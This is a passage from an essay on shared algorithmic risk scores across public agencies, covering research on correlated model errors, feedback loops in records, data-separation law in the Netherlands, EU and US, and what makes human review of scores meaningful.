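Both columns contain 300 wrong flags, but with sharing, 171 fewer people are wrongly flagged, and the number with three wrong flags rises from 1 to 100. Whether that is better depends on how the harm adds up. If every flag does the same harm, the total harm is the same. If the first flag does most of the damage, perhaps because the family never trusts the council again, sharing does less harm overall. If the harms compound, sharing does more. A man whose benefit stops can ask the council for time to pay his rent, but if the council has also flagged him as a bad risk, he may lose his flat. One service can often soften another's mistake like this, so compounding seems more likely for serious decisions. For a flag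 that leads only to a phone call, sharing is probably better because it bothers fewer people.

Missed cases are less evenly balanced, because a person in need may only need one agency to notice. If three agencies independently miss 10 percent of people in need, all three will miss the same person in 1 case out of 1,000, compared with 100 out of 1,000 if they share a score. The English children's models described earlier missed four out of five children at risk. At that rate, 51 percent of these children would be missed by all three agencies if each used an independent model, and 80 percent if they shared one.

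When agencies share a system, agreement between them also loses its value as evidence. Suppose 5 percent of families need a safeguarding visit, and a system flags 70 percent of those families and 10 percent of the rest. A family with one flag then has a 27 percent chance of needing the visit. Three flags from independent systems with the same accuracy would raise the chance to 95 percent, but three flags from one shared score leave it at 27 percent, because the second and third only repeat the first. An official who sees flags from housing, health and the police, and doesn't know they all come from the same score, could be far too confident that the family needs a visit.

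Separate systems would not do as well as the table's independent column suggests, because caseworkers in different agencies share training and prejudices, and they phone each other.

### What researchers have measured

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the general problem *outcome homogenisation*, which means that particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

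H = P(all systems fail a person) / (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ),

where Pᵢ is the failure rate of system i. Independent systems score 1. The shared score in the table scores 0.1 / 0.001, or 100.

They then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. One experiment used American census data to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The three models were trained either on the same people's records or each on a different sample of people from the same population. Across three datasets, sharing records generally made outcomes more homogeneous, though the effect sometimes vanished or reversed. In a dataset of German loans, the ordinary error rates were almost identical under both arrangements, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference. The census results also showed more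 homogenisation for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss it too.

These findings are relevant to systems like Barking and Dagenham's, because separate models trained on the same files can still make errors about the same resident.

Commercial products show the pattern more clearly. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared three products on each of eleven datasets of speech, text and faces. On one speech dataset, the products' error rates were 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. When a product improved, 27 percent of its earlier errors were on cases that both rivals also got wrong, but those cases made up only about 10 percent of the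 errors it corrected. A supplier can therefore report better average accuracy while the people whom every product fails see almost no change. Toups and colleagues also looked at diagnoses of skin disease and found that dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than the models', although only the models became more homogeneous on darker skin.

The best evidence from decisions that affected real people is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4.2 million applications that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and the company's models used the results to recommend them for a position or not. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce. An earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000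 invented applications to 108 large American companies, showed no such excess. The two datasets cover different kinds of jobs and countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Two details of the pymetrics case matter for public services. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone throughout that period. One entry in linked data can have a similarly lasting effect. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Residents cannot lower their risk this way because they have only one benefits office.

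Buying from different suppliers may not restore independence. Many products are now built on *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. The 2022 experiments gave mixed results for these models. With photographs, models trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than models adapted from a shared foundation model, contrary to what the researchers expected. With text, homogenisation was greatest where developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a thin layer on top.

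Later work on language models is less reassuring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did the more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

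*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten openly available models before and after *post-training*, when developers tune a raw model to be useful. In simulated hiring, the rate of systemic exclusion, meaning consistent rejection, rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Post-training also made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs, so their agreement was partly about merit. But it also made most of them disfavour older applicants, and exclusion after post-training ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups. Neither experiment involved public services, but they suggest that a hospital and a council using different products should test whether one product would catch the other's mistakes before relying on it to do so.

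### Does concentration matter if someone has to lose?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans", single systems that shut the same people out of a whole field of opportunity. They think this is wrong even if the excluded people belong to no recognisable social group. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people excluded stays the same when employers share an algorithm. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without however many algorithms the employers use, because whoever comes second at one firm is first in line at the next. A shared algorithm changes who goes without, but they see no general reason to expect that it will exclude disadvantaged groups more often.

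The reply works for jobs because each person takes one and leaves the queue, but people who receive one public service usually stay in the queue for others. If three services each have 100 places for 1,000 people, and all use one ranking, 100 people get all three services and 900 get nothing. With three independent rankings, 271 people would get at least one service. Giving all three services to the same 100 people would still be right if they needed all three, but that has to be shown. The reply also assumes a fixed number of places, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails where everyone above a set score gets through. Many public flags use such a threshold. In this field, the reply therefore holds for little besides supported flats, where each person needs only one.

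Their stronger argument for sharing is that discrimination is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking, and that a correction then reaches every institution as quickly as the mistake did.

Sharing a system can make decisions worse on average, even when it is better than what each institution had before. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own judgement or a shared ranking that is more accurate. They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, a shared ranking can be accurate enough that each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire weaker candidates than if both had used their own judgement. This happens because the second firm chooses from what remains of the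 same flawed list, when a fresh assessment might have caught an error in it.

This doesn't happen at every level of accuracy, since a nearly perfect shared ranking is better than two mediocre judges. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), using a different model of hiring, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. For public bodies, the earlier result applies most directly when two of them fill places from the same list, as two hostels might. The second hostel should assess the remaining people afresh if it can afford to.

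### Records that the system produces

If a high score leads to a visit, and the record of the visit feeds the next score, the system is partly predicting its own effects.

Two hypothetical families live the same way and face the same risks. One has a score of 10, just enough to trigger a visit. The other has 9, because a receptionist forgot to log a missed appointment. A social worker visits the first family, finds nothing wrong and records the visit, which adds 2 points. The school sees a score of 12 and calls the parents to a meeting, which adds another 2. The benefits office sees 14 and opens a check, and the score reaches 16. The gap between the families has grown from one point to seven, although neither family has changed. There is no false entry to correct, because the visit, the meeting and the check all took place.

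Linking institutions strengthens this loop. Let *m* be the average number of further contacts that one contact causes through the score. As long as *m* is below 1, a single contact leads to

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*) contacts in all.

If one institution reads the records and *m* is 0.2, the total is 1.25. If three institutions read them and each responds at that rate, *m* is 0.6 and the total is 2.5. Tripling the number of institutions therefore increases the extra contacts sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. If *m* reached 1, contacts would keep increasing until the staff ran out of time.

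Retraining the model on records shaped by this loop can make differences in monitoring look like differences in risk. Suppose 20 percent of families have a serious incident each year, whether or not agencies watch them closely, and agencies record 30 percent of incidents in families they rarely see but 60 percent in families they watch. The records will show incidents in 6 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second. A model trained on these records will treat watched families as twice as risky, and a test against the same records will appear to confirm this. Visits that prevent incidents cause the opposite error by making high-risk families look safe, as with the job programmes described earlier.

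These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in a working system would have to be measured. The same effect is possible in Allegheny County, where version 2 of the screening tool drew on child welfare records, so an investigation that followed a high score could affect the family's score at the next report. The county's rule that investigators never see the score prevents it from influencing what they write, but the investigation itself still goes on record.

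Agencies could label every contact that a recommendation prompted, and developers could leave those contacts out of later scores. Agencies could also visit a random sample of the families they rarely see, to learn how much the records miss. The visits would be the better test, but they would mean sending officials to families whom nobody suspects of anything.

### Working to the measure

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a joint objective rewards fewer hospital days, a hospital can reduce them by treating frail patients sooner or by sending a patient home to a daughter who has to give up her job to look after him. The objective registers the same improvement in both cases.

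Hedden and Raghavan discuss this problem for people trying to raise their own scores, using an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan. In that model, gaming raises only one score, but by a lot, while real improvement raises all of them a little. The same reasoning plausibly applies to agencies. If a trick adds 6 points to one measure and better work adds 3 points to each of three, an agency judged on that one measure alone gains more from the trick. If its funder averages all three, the trick is worth 2 points and better work is worth 3. Several measures don't always help, though, because an agency that needs to do well on only one of them can still pick the easiest to game.

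The most obvious trick is for one institution to move its costs to another. A hospital with its own budget gains by discharging patients early into care that the council pays for. A joint objective that counts both budgets would remove that gain, which is an argument for it. But there would still be an incentive to move costs to anyone whose budget it doesn't count, such as relatives, charities or a neighbouring council. Adding more budgets to the objective shifts the costs to whoever is still left out, and eventually to people who keep no accounts.

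Agencies can also pass the people who are hardest to help to other agencies. New Zealand's plan to contract for outcomes, such as fewer people on the Jobseeker benefit, would reward a local group for working with claimants who were about to find jobs anyway. The claimants with the worst prospects would stay with whichever agency is not allowed to refuse them. With linked data, analysts can follow a person after the transfer and see whether they got a job or just disappeared from one agency's figures.

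People sometimes enter false information to help someone. A caseworker who learns that ticking "risk of homelessness" moves a family up the list has a good reason to tick it for a family that needs help with something else, and she may be serving that family well. But if the record is shared, other agencies now hold a false warning, and the next version of the model will learn from it. Colleagues in her own office might know what the tick really means, but an analyst at another institution won't.

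### If institutions need people less

Agencies that game a measure still depend on staff and the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs people to pay taxes and officials to carry out its decisions, which gives people influence that isn't written into law. If AI takes over more of the work, institutions will have less reason to look after the people who used to do it, and human influence over institutions will erode. Ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. The paper argues that the result could be an existential catastrophe in which people can't steer the societies they live in.

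A recommendation that an official still signs doesn't reduce the state's need for taxpayers or take away anyone's vote. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches a pathway in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic necessities, but a risk score for families plays no obvious part in it.

The argument applies better to the officials themselves. Today, a government that wanted to stop benefits unlawfully would need hundreds of caseworkers to go along with it, and some would refuse or delay. If software prepared every decision and ten people signed them, the government would need only those ten. Requiring signatures preserves this check only as long as staff could do the work without the system and are willing to disagree with it. The evidence so far suggests that both conditions have held. Barking and Dagenham's staff managed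 with simple filters while its models were off, and officials in Allegheny County often overrode the automatic screen-ins.

Many of the people who rely most on public services, such as young children and severely disabled adults, do little paid work and pay little tax. If institutions served only those they needed, as the argument assumes, these people would have had nothing long before AI. Law, other people's votes and professional conscience protect them. A defender of the argument can answer that law and conscience also work through the people who staff institutions, so they too would weaken if the staff were gone. That seems right, and it means the number and independence of caseworkers matter more than the argument about taxes.

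*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises a different assumption, which the scenario shares with a similar one by Kasirzadeh, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment or public anger might well interrupt that progress. The objection is important for forecasts about whole societies, but it matters less for a single benefits office, which could dismiss most of its caseworkers and rely on a score without any further progress in AI.

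## Why institutions were kept apart, and what linking them removes

Caseworkers who would refuse an unlawful instruction protect the public. An older protection is that the police usually don't know what a person's doctor knows. Two legal rules maintain this separation, and anyone who builds a cross-institution system has to account for both.

*Purpose limitation* means that a body that collects data for one purpose generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), compatibility depends on, among other things, how closely the two purposes are connected, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the person. A council that holds addresses for tax bills could probably use them to plan refuse collection, but using them to find out which benefit claimants secretly live together would be much harder to defend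 as compatible. Incompatible reuse is still allowed if the person consents, or if a statute permits it and is a necessary and proportionate means of protecting an important public interest. A parliament can therefore permit links that institutions could not make on their own, and the dispute is then about whether the statute is justified.

*Professional confidentiality* is the duty of professionals such as doctors, therapists and lawyers not to pass on what a patient or client reveals, unless that person agrees, the law requires or allows it or, in many countries, somebody is in serious danger.

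### Separation as a form of oversight

A man who drinks too much may tell his doctor because the doctor does not report it to the police or the benefits office. This separation protects his treatment as well as his privacy, since a doctor who does not know about the drinking may prescribe the wrong drug.

Separation also lets institutions check each other. If a benefits office sanctions a woman for missing an interview, and a hospital's records show that she was on a ward that day, the hospital's evidence is valuable because the benefits office had no part in producing it. Police who want a patient's file must normally ask for it and give a reason, and the hospital can refuse. Each request lets the hospital, which has different duties, review what the police plan to do. A permanent data feed replaces these reviews with a single one, carried out when officials sign the sharing agreement and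 don't yet know which patients it will affect.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid institutions that keep records on them. The sociologist Sarah Brayne reported in 2014, from American survey data, that people whom the police had stopped, arrested or jailed were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep formal records, but no less likely to take part in religious or voluntary groups. This suggests they were avoiding records rather than withdrawing from everything, although other differences between people with and without police contact could also explain the pattern. The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), also thought it plausible that people would give the government less information if they did not trust it to protect their privacy, but cited no measurements.

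The size of the effect matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose 150 parents in a town have told their doctors about a drug problem, and 15 of them have children in danger. If the doctors' records go automatically to children's services, the services could learn of all 15. But if a third of such parents then stop telling their doctors, the services learn of only 10, and 50 parents lose the chance of treatment. The services would learn of even fewer if the parents with the most to hide were the first to stop. The linked data would not reveal this loss, because a patient who has stopped mentioning his drug use looks the same in the records as one who has stopped using drugs.

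### The case against separation

The opposing argument is that people in danger go unnoticed when institutions are kept apart. The main evidence is the Gladsaxe and English file reviews described earlier, which often found that agencies had failed to combine what they knew about a child.

This evidence is serious, but it comes from cases that went wrong. With hindsight, a missed appointment and a run of school absences look like a pattern. A reviewer who reads only the files of harmed children can't tell how many other children had the same two entries and were not harmed. A failure to share also doesn't prove that a legal rule was the obstacle, since a social worker may have been free to phone the school and not thought of it.

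The two bodies of evidence are partly about different kinds of information sharing. The reviews support letting professionals talk to each other when one of them is worried about a particular child, which confidentiality rules often already allow. They give weaker support to searching everyone's records for people nobody is worried about. Such searches are also the most likely to frighten patients, because they can happen without any suspicion. Their defenders can fairly reply that they may be the only way to find a child when no single professional knows enough to worry.

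### SyRI

The best-known judgment on a search of that kind concerns SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication"), which the Dutch government used to link records and look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes and for breaches of labour law. A coalition of civil society groups sued the state, and The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020.

Municipalities, two benefits agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could form an alliance and ask the minister to run SyRI for a project, typically covering one neighbourhood. A separate foundation then joined their files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. According to the state, each indicator was worth points, rarer indicators were worth more, and a total above a preset cut-off produced a potential hit. The foundation restored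 the identities behind the potential hits and sent them to analysts at the inspectorate, who removed false positives. The minister then issued a *risk report*, which marked a person as worth investigating and could stay in a register for two years. Police and prosecutors could not supply data to SyRI, but they could ask for its reports.

The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, student finance and whether someone had to take an integration course. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, exaggerated slightly when it remarked that it was difficult to think of personal data the list would not cover. Police files were not on the list, and the only health category was whether a person had health insurance. But the list was long enough to describe most of a poor household's dealings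 with the state. An earlier Dutch project had even compared water consumption with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

The court accepted several parts of the state's case. It agreed that fraud damages support for social security, that the government should use new technology against it, and that the sums involved showed a pressing social need. It also found the purposes of the data exchange specific enough. It did not require the state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, though the claimants said the projects had achieved nothing. A government can therefore win this part of a privacy case without the kind of evidence of effectiveness discussed earlier for risk scores.

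The court found that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows interference only where it is lawful and "necessary in a democratic society". It gave two main reasons.

The first was secrecy. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, because people could then adjust their behaviour. It had no legal duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or even that a risk report about them existed. The court could not check the state's claim that the model was a simple decision tree, and did not see how people could defend themselves against a report they could not understand. The court also saw a risk that the system would make links based on bias, for example against poorer people or people with an immigrant background, and SyRI had so far run only in what the government called problem districts. Human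 analysts removed false positives, but this did not reassure the court because the method behind the final selection was also secret.

The second reason matters even more for systems that span institutions. Each participating body checked whether SyRI needed the data it would supply, but nobody independent reviewed the combined data beforehand. The court held that the separate checks did not amount to a comprehensive review. That seems right, because a housing office can truthfully conclude that its addresses are necessary and harmless, and a water company can conclude the same about its meter readings, without either considering what the two together reveal about who sleeps where. An advisory group did look at whole projects, but its advice was not binding, it had no explicit legal basis, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

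The court struck down the provisions on SyRI but left in place the general provision that lets the same bodies exchange data to fight fraud. It did not rule out risk profiles as such, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which judges had accepted links between a limited set of files, with profiles based on objective criteria. It refused to order the state to publish its models or destroy everything it had collected, and it left open whether other safeguards could make up for keeping a model secret. A legislature could therefore try again with fewer kinds of data, an explanation of the indicators and an independent review.

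### The Dutch partnerships Act

The Dutch parliament has since passed a much more detailed law on data sharing, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect on 1 March 2025. Its text, Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), regulates four kinds of partnership. Three deal with financial or organised crime. The fourth, the Care and Safety Houses, is the closest thing in Dutch law to an institution that joins health, welfare and justice.

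A Care and Safety House brings together the police, prosecutors, the prison service, the child protection board, the mayor, the municipal executive and the municipal health service. Probation organisations, mental health institutions and other private bodies also take part. The participants discuss complicated cases and agree on what each will do. The purpose is to prevent and reduce crime, serious nuisance and unsafe situations, so care is partly a means to public order. The participants may pool data on a person's housing, income, debts, health, family relations, police record and care, and similar data on people close to that person.

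Staatsblad's *Besluit gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), the decree that fills in the details, lets the Houses share data only about people with problems in several areas of life that have led, or clearly threaten to lead, to crime, serious nuisance or danger. An effective plan for the person must also need help from more than one sector. The data is therefore about someone an official is already worried about, although the Houses may also draw up lists of priority cases using criteria they must publish.

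In the crime partnerships, the Act reverses the usual default. A participant must supply the listed data if they are necessary, unless it sees weighty reasons not to. It can still refuse, but it now has to find the reasons for doing so. The same default applies in the Houses to bodies without a medical duty of secrecy, but doctors and youth care professionals may share data only with the person's explicit consent, where another law requires or allows disclosure, or where good care makes it necessary. They can also attach conditions to what the House passes on.

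That protects what patients say in the consulting room fairly well, but health information can still reach a House another way. The list of data includes the care and services a person has been assessed for or receives. A council might tell a House that it pays for a man's supported housing, and the House could then infer that he has a mental illness without asking his psychiatrist.

Several of the Act's safeguards look like answers to the SyRI judgment.

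- **A lawfulness advisory committee** has to assess new kinds of processing and changes to existing ones. Unlike the SyRI group, it has a basis in statute, it can give advice without anyone asking, and a member who disagrees can add a separate note. But the participants appoint its members, and their directors may depart from its advice if they document their reasons and report them to the committee and to a data protection officer.
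- **Logging** means that the systems record electronically how people use personal data. Participants may use the logs only to check lawfulness, for internal controls, for security and in court proceedings.
- **Audits** test whether a partnership complies with the Act and the GDPR. The auditor must be independent of the participants, the Dutch data protection authority gets a copy of the results, and a partnership that fails must arrange a second check within a year.
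- **Traceable outcomes** are compulsory wherever a partnership uses automated analysis. It may not use an algorithm whose results people cannot follow and verify, and it must explain its patterns, indicators or other underlying logic to the public.

The committee only partly meets the court's objection. It can look at the whole combination of data, which no participant in a SyRI project had to do, but its members still work for or represent the bodies that want the data. A written reason for ignoring its advice at least gives an auditor or a judge something to examine. The rule on traceable outcomes is stricter than anything in the SyRI legislation, but it doesn't specify who must be able to follow the result, and an analyst with the full model can trace many calculations that the person affected could not. The decree names one body in each partnership as a contact point for affected people.

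Only one partnership, iCOV, may use automated analysis at present. It is the "infobox" for criminal and unexplained wealth, and includes tax, police and financial supervisory bodies. Its participants can choose and publish a theme, such as a type of money laundering, and set indicators based on research, statistical testing and expert knowledge. Software then applies the indicators to coded records and produces a first report without names. If that report contains clear and objective signs of unlawful gain in a particular record, a participant can apply for a report that identifies the person. Before anyone receives a result, a human must assess whether the analysis was careful.

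The government could extend automated analysis to the other two crime partnerships by decree, but the Act contains no such power for the Care and Safety Houses. So Dutch law allows officials to combine health records with police records and software to search linked records for suspects, but it does not allow the same partnership to do both.

The separation between them isn't complete. An iCOV participant that also belongs to a regional partnership against organised crime may take a report there if the partnership is discussing the same person. That partnership may then exchange the information needed to coordinate its measures with a Care and Safety House. An automated finding about a man's money could therefore influence how the House deals with him. Much less information can pass in the other direction, because partnerships may not share data under medical confidentiality with each other.

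The Council of State also objected that an early draft of this Act was too open-ended and left essentials, such as which partnerships could share data, to later decrees. The final Act names four partnerships but still allows others to be added by decree to combat serious crime, large-scale misuse of public money and large-scale tax evasion. A second Act, passed a week later, gave parliament a stronger say in those additions.

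Nobody can yet tell how well the safeguards work. The first compulsory audits are due in March 2027, two years after the rules took effect, and then every four years. The minister has until March 2030 to report to parliament on the Act's effects. Partnerships must publish annual reports, but the participants write these themselves and mainly cover how useful recipients found the results. An auditor might also find every procedure in order without checking whether the people discussed in a House were better off.

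### The European ban on social scoring

The Dutch Act mainly governs who may share. The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other end, by looking at what happens to the person. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned certain AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time on the basis of their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to either of two things:

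1. unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose, or
2. unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

The first ground applies purpose limitation to the consequences of using data. Even if the data reached a second institution lawfully, that institution's treatment of people based on it could still be illegal.

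Suppose a regional health service builds a score from three years of psychiatric diagnoses, missed appointments and emergency visits to find patients who need more support. The probation service then uses the score to decide how often to see the people it supervises.

The ban covers only AI systems. A model that software has fitted to old cases probably counts as one, but a simple points table that officials wrote by hand probably doesn't. The health score clearly evaluates people over time, by both their behaviour and their personal characteristics. Whether the treatment is unfavourable depends on what probation does with the score. High scorers are worse off if they must report every week and risk going back to court when they fail to, but not if they are only offered a counsellor and can decline.

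The hard part is deciding whether health care and probation are *unrelated* contexts. The Act does not define the word. They seem to be unrelated, because the patient gave the information to get treatment and the two services owe him different duties. The probation service could reply that mental illness affects how a person copes with supervision. That reply is much stronger if a court has made psychiatric treatment a condition of the sentence, because the court has then made the two contexts overlap. It is weak if the person is on probation for shoplifting and his diagnosis is ten years old.

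Even if the contexts are related, the second ground still applies, because three missed appointments with a psychiatrist would hardly justify a year of weekly reporting. The burdensome version of the score therefore looks unlawful. The probation service could argue otherwise, since the Act's preamble leaves room for lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose under national or EU law, and a statute on probation might provide such a purpose.

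The ban is not limited to automatic decisions, so leaving the decision to a probation officer might not avoid it. It also covers putting a system into service as well as using it, so the health service could not safely say that only probation had done anything wrong. The ban would probably also apply to the imaginary optimiser described earlier, which withheld a man's benefit because that made an arrest less likely. It would have much less effect on a score that only decides who gets help first, unless losing one's place in the queue counts as unfavourable treatment.

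### Pasco County

A record can take on a very different meaning when it moves from one institution to another. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, was keeping a list of 420 schoolchildren it thought likely to become criminals. The office had combined its own files with school records, such as grades and absences, and with the state's child-welfare records. Poor marks, suffering abuse and witnessing violence at home all counted against a child. The office did not tell the children or their parents. It said the list helped deputies who worked in schools to offer mentoring and support.

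Some deputies may well have used it that way. But a child-welfare agency records abuse because the child needs protection, and the sheriff's office treated the same entry as a sign that the child might one day offend. A girl thinking of telling a teacher about abuse at home would have had a reason to keep quiet if she had known how the sheriff's office used these records.

The lawsuit that followed was about a different list, for which the sheriff's office scored residents mainly on their criminal histories. Deputies repeatedly visited the homes of those the office considered likely to reoffend, sometimes at night, and some families received citations for things like overgrown grass. Four residents sued in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. When it settled in December 2024, the office admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights,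 agreed to pay 105,000 dollars and promised not to restart the programme.

The settlement went clearly against the home visits, but it set no rule about sending school or child-welfare records to the police. The plaintiffs could sue because deputies had come to their homes. A child who had not been told she was on a list would have found it much harder to show a court what had happened to her.

### The American order on information silos

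In March 2025 the US government adopted a policy that treats separation between agencies mainly as an obstacle. Trump (2025) said in *Executive Order 14243* that the policy was meant to reduce bureaucratic duplication and improve detection of overpayments and fraud. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), agency heads must give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and allow agencies to share and consolidate them. They must also secure "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data in third-party databases. The campaign group POGO objected that the order went against good data security practice and served deportation at the expense of privacy.

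Fighting fraud is as legitimate an aim for the American order as it was in the Hague case. But the Dutch legislation at least listed its 17 categories of data and required a request for each project, whereas the American order starts from access to everything unclassified. American courts have mostly ruled on one set of records at a time, with differing results, and have not issued a general ruling on separation.

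States have had some success in protecting the data they hold. In September 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia won a temporary block on a federal demand for sensitive data about people who receive food assistance, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Win Order Blocking USDA Demand for SNAP Recipients' Data* (2025). Challenges to data sharing within the federal government have been less successful. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records "in order for those members to do their work". The unsigned order, quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*, contained little further explanation.

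In March 2026, courts ruled on two union challenges to DOGE's access to data, both on procedural grounds. In the case about the Treasury's payment system, the unions had the right to sue but lost because they had not identified a "final agency action", which American administrative law requires (Bloomberg Government, *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data*, 2026). In the other, a judge let the unions' privacy claims go forward because the facts were in dispute, but rejected the claim that DOGE had exceeded its authority (MLex, *Unions’ case over US DOGE data access survives; authority challenge dismissed*, 2026). The Treasury ruling suggests that when officials link records through a long series of small grants of access, there may never be one formal decision that anybody can challenge.

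Courts also depend on agencies to describe what they have shared. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* describes a suit over tax records in which the plaintiffs argued that a late declaration had cast doubt on the tax authority's earlier account of its policy. They said the appeal court could not rule properly without the full history. The dispute was still before that court in April 2026.

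The largest case is SAVE, a federal service with roots in a 1986 law, which agencies used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits and licences. The government added Social Security data, extended SAVE to citizens born in the United States and let states search it in bulk to check their voter rolls. This is the clearest example of records being used for a new purpose, although the expansion is based on a separate March 2025 order about elections rather than the order about silos from the same month.

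Old records turned out to be unreliable for the new purpose. The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder* cites an investigation by the Texas Tribune and ProPublica, which found that at least 87 people in Texas were wrongly flagged as noncitizens. The official in charge of SAVE said that it could not always find the most current citizenship information. An outdated entry that may do no harm in a pension file for decades can stop somebody from voting once an election office relies on it.

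On 22 June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan set the expansion aside. She held that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the rules on public notice. She wrote that Congress had acted decades ago to prevent "precisely this type of centralized data bank", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*. An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, according to *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*, a press release from EPIC, one of the plaintiffs.

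The Supreme Court then suspended it, apparently by six votes to three. Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that the majority expected the government to win under a 1996 statute on access to information, and thought the immediate effect would be small because federal law forbids mass removals from voter rolls in the 90 days before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had weighed the harm to the government but ignored the harm to lawful voters. The order is provisional, so states can use the expanded system for individual checks before the November elections while the system's legality is undecided.

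## What makes human oversight meaningful

Once a permanent data link replaces case-by-case requests between institutions, the person who receives the system's output becomes the main check on it. Laws and policies often require a human at that point, but that person can be present, and even sign the decision, without being able to change anything important.

Adding detail to the earlier invented case, in which a probation service uses a health score, shows where the difficulties lie. A health service leads a partnership with a council and a probation service. Its model uses medical and housing records to estimate each person's risk of a mental health crisis in the next six months. A probation officer receives a score of 17 out of 20 for a man she supervises, with a suggestion that he report weekly instead of monthly. Medical confidentiality prevents her from seeing the records behind the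 score. She can accept the suggestion with one click, but she must give written reasons to reject it.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

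1. *Causal power*: the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects.
2. *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
3. *Self-control*: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
4. *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to the other interests involved.

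On this account, a reviewer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing a risk, and an effective reviewer also has fitting intentions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify what degree is enough in a given setting.

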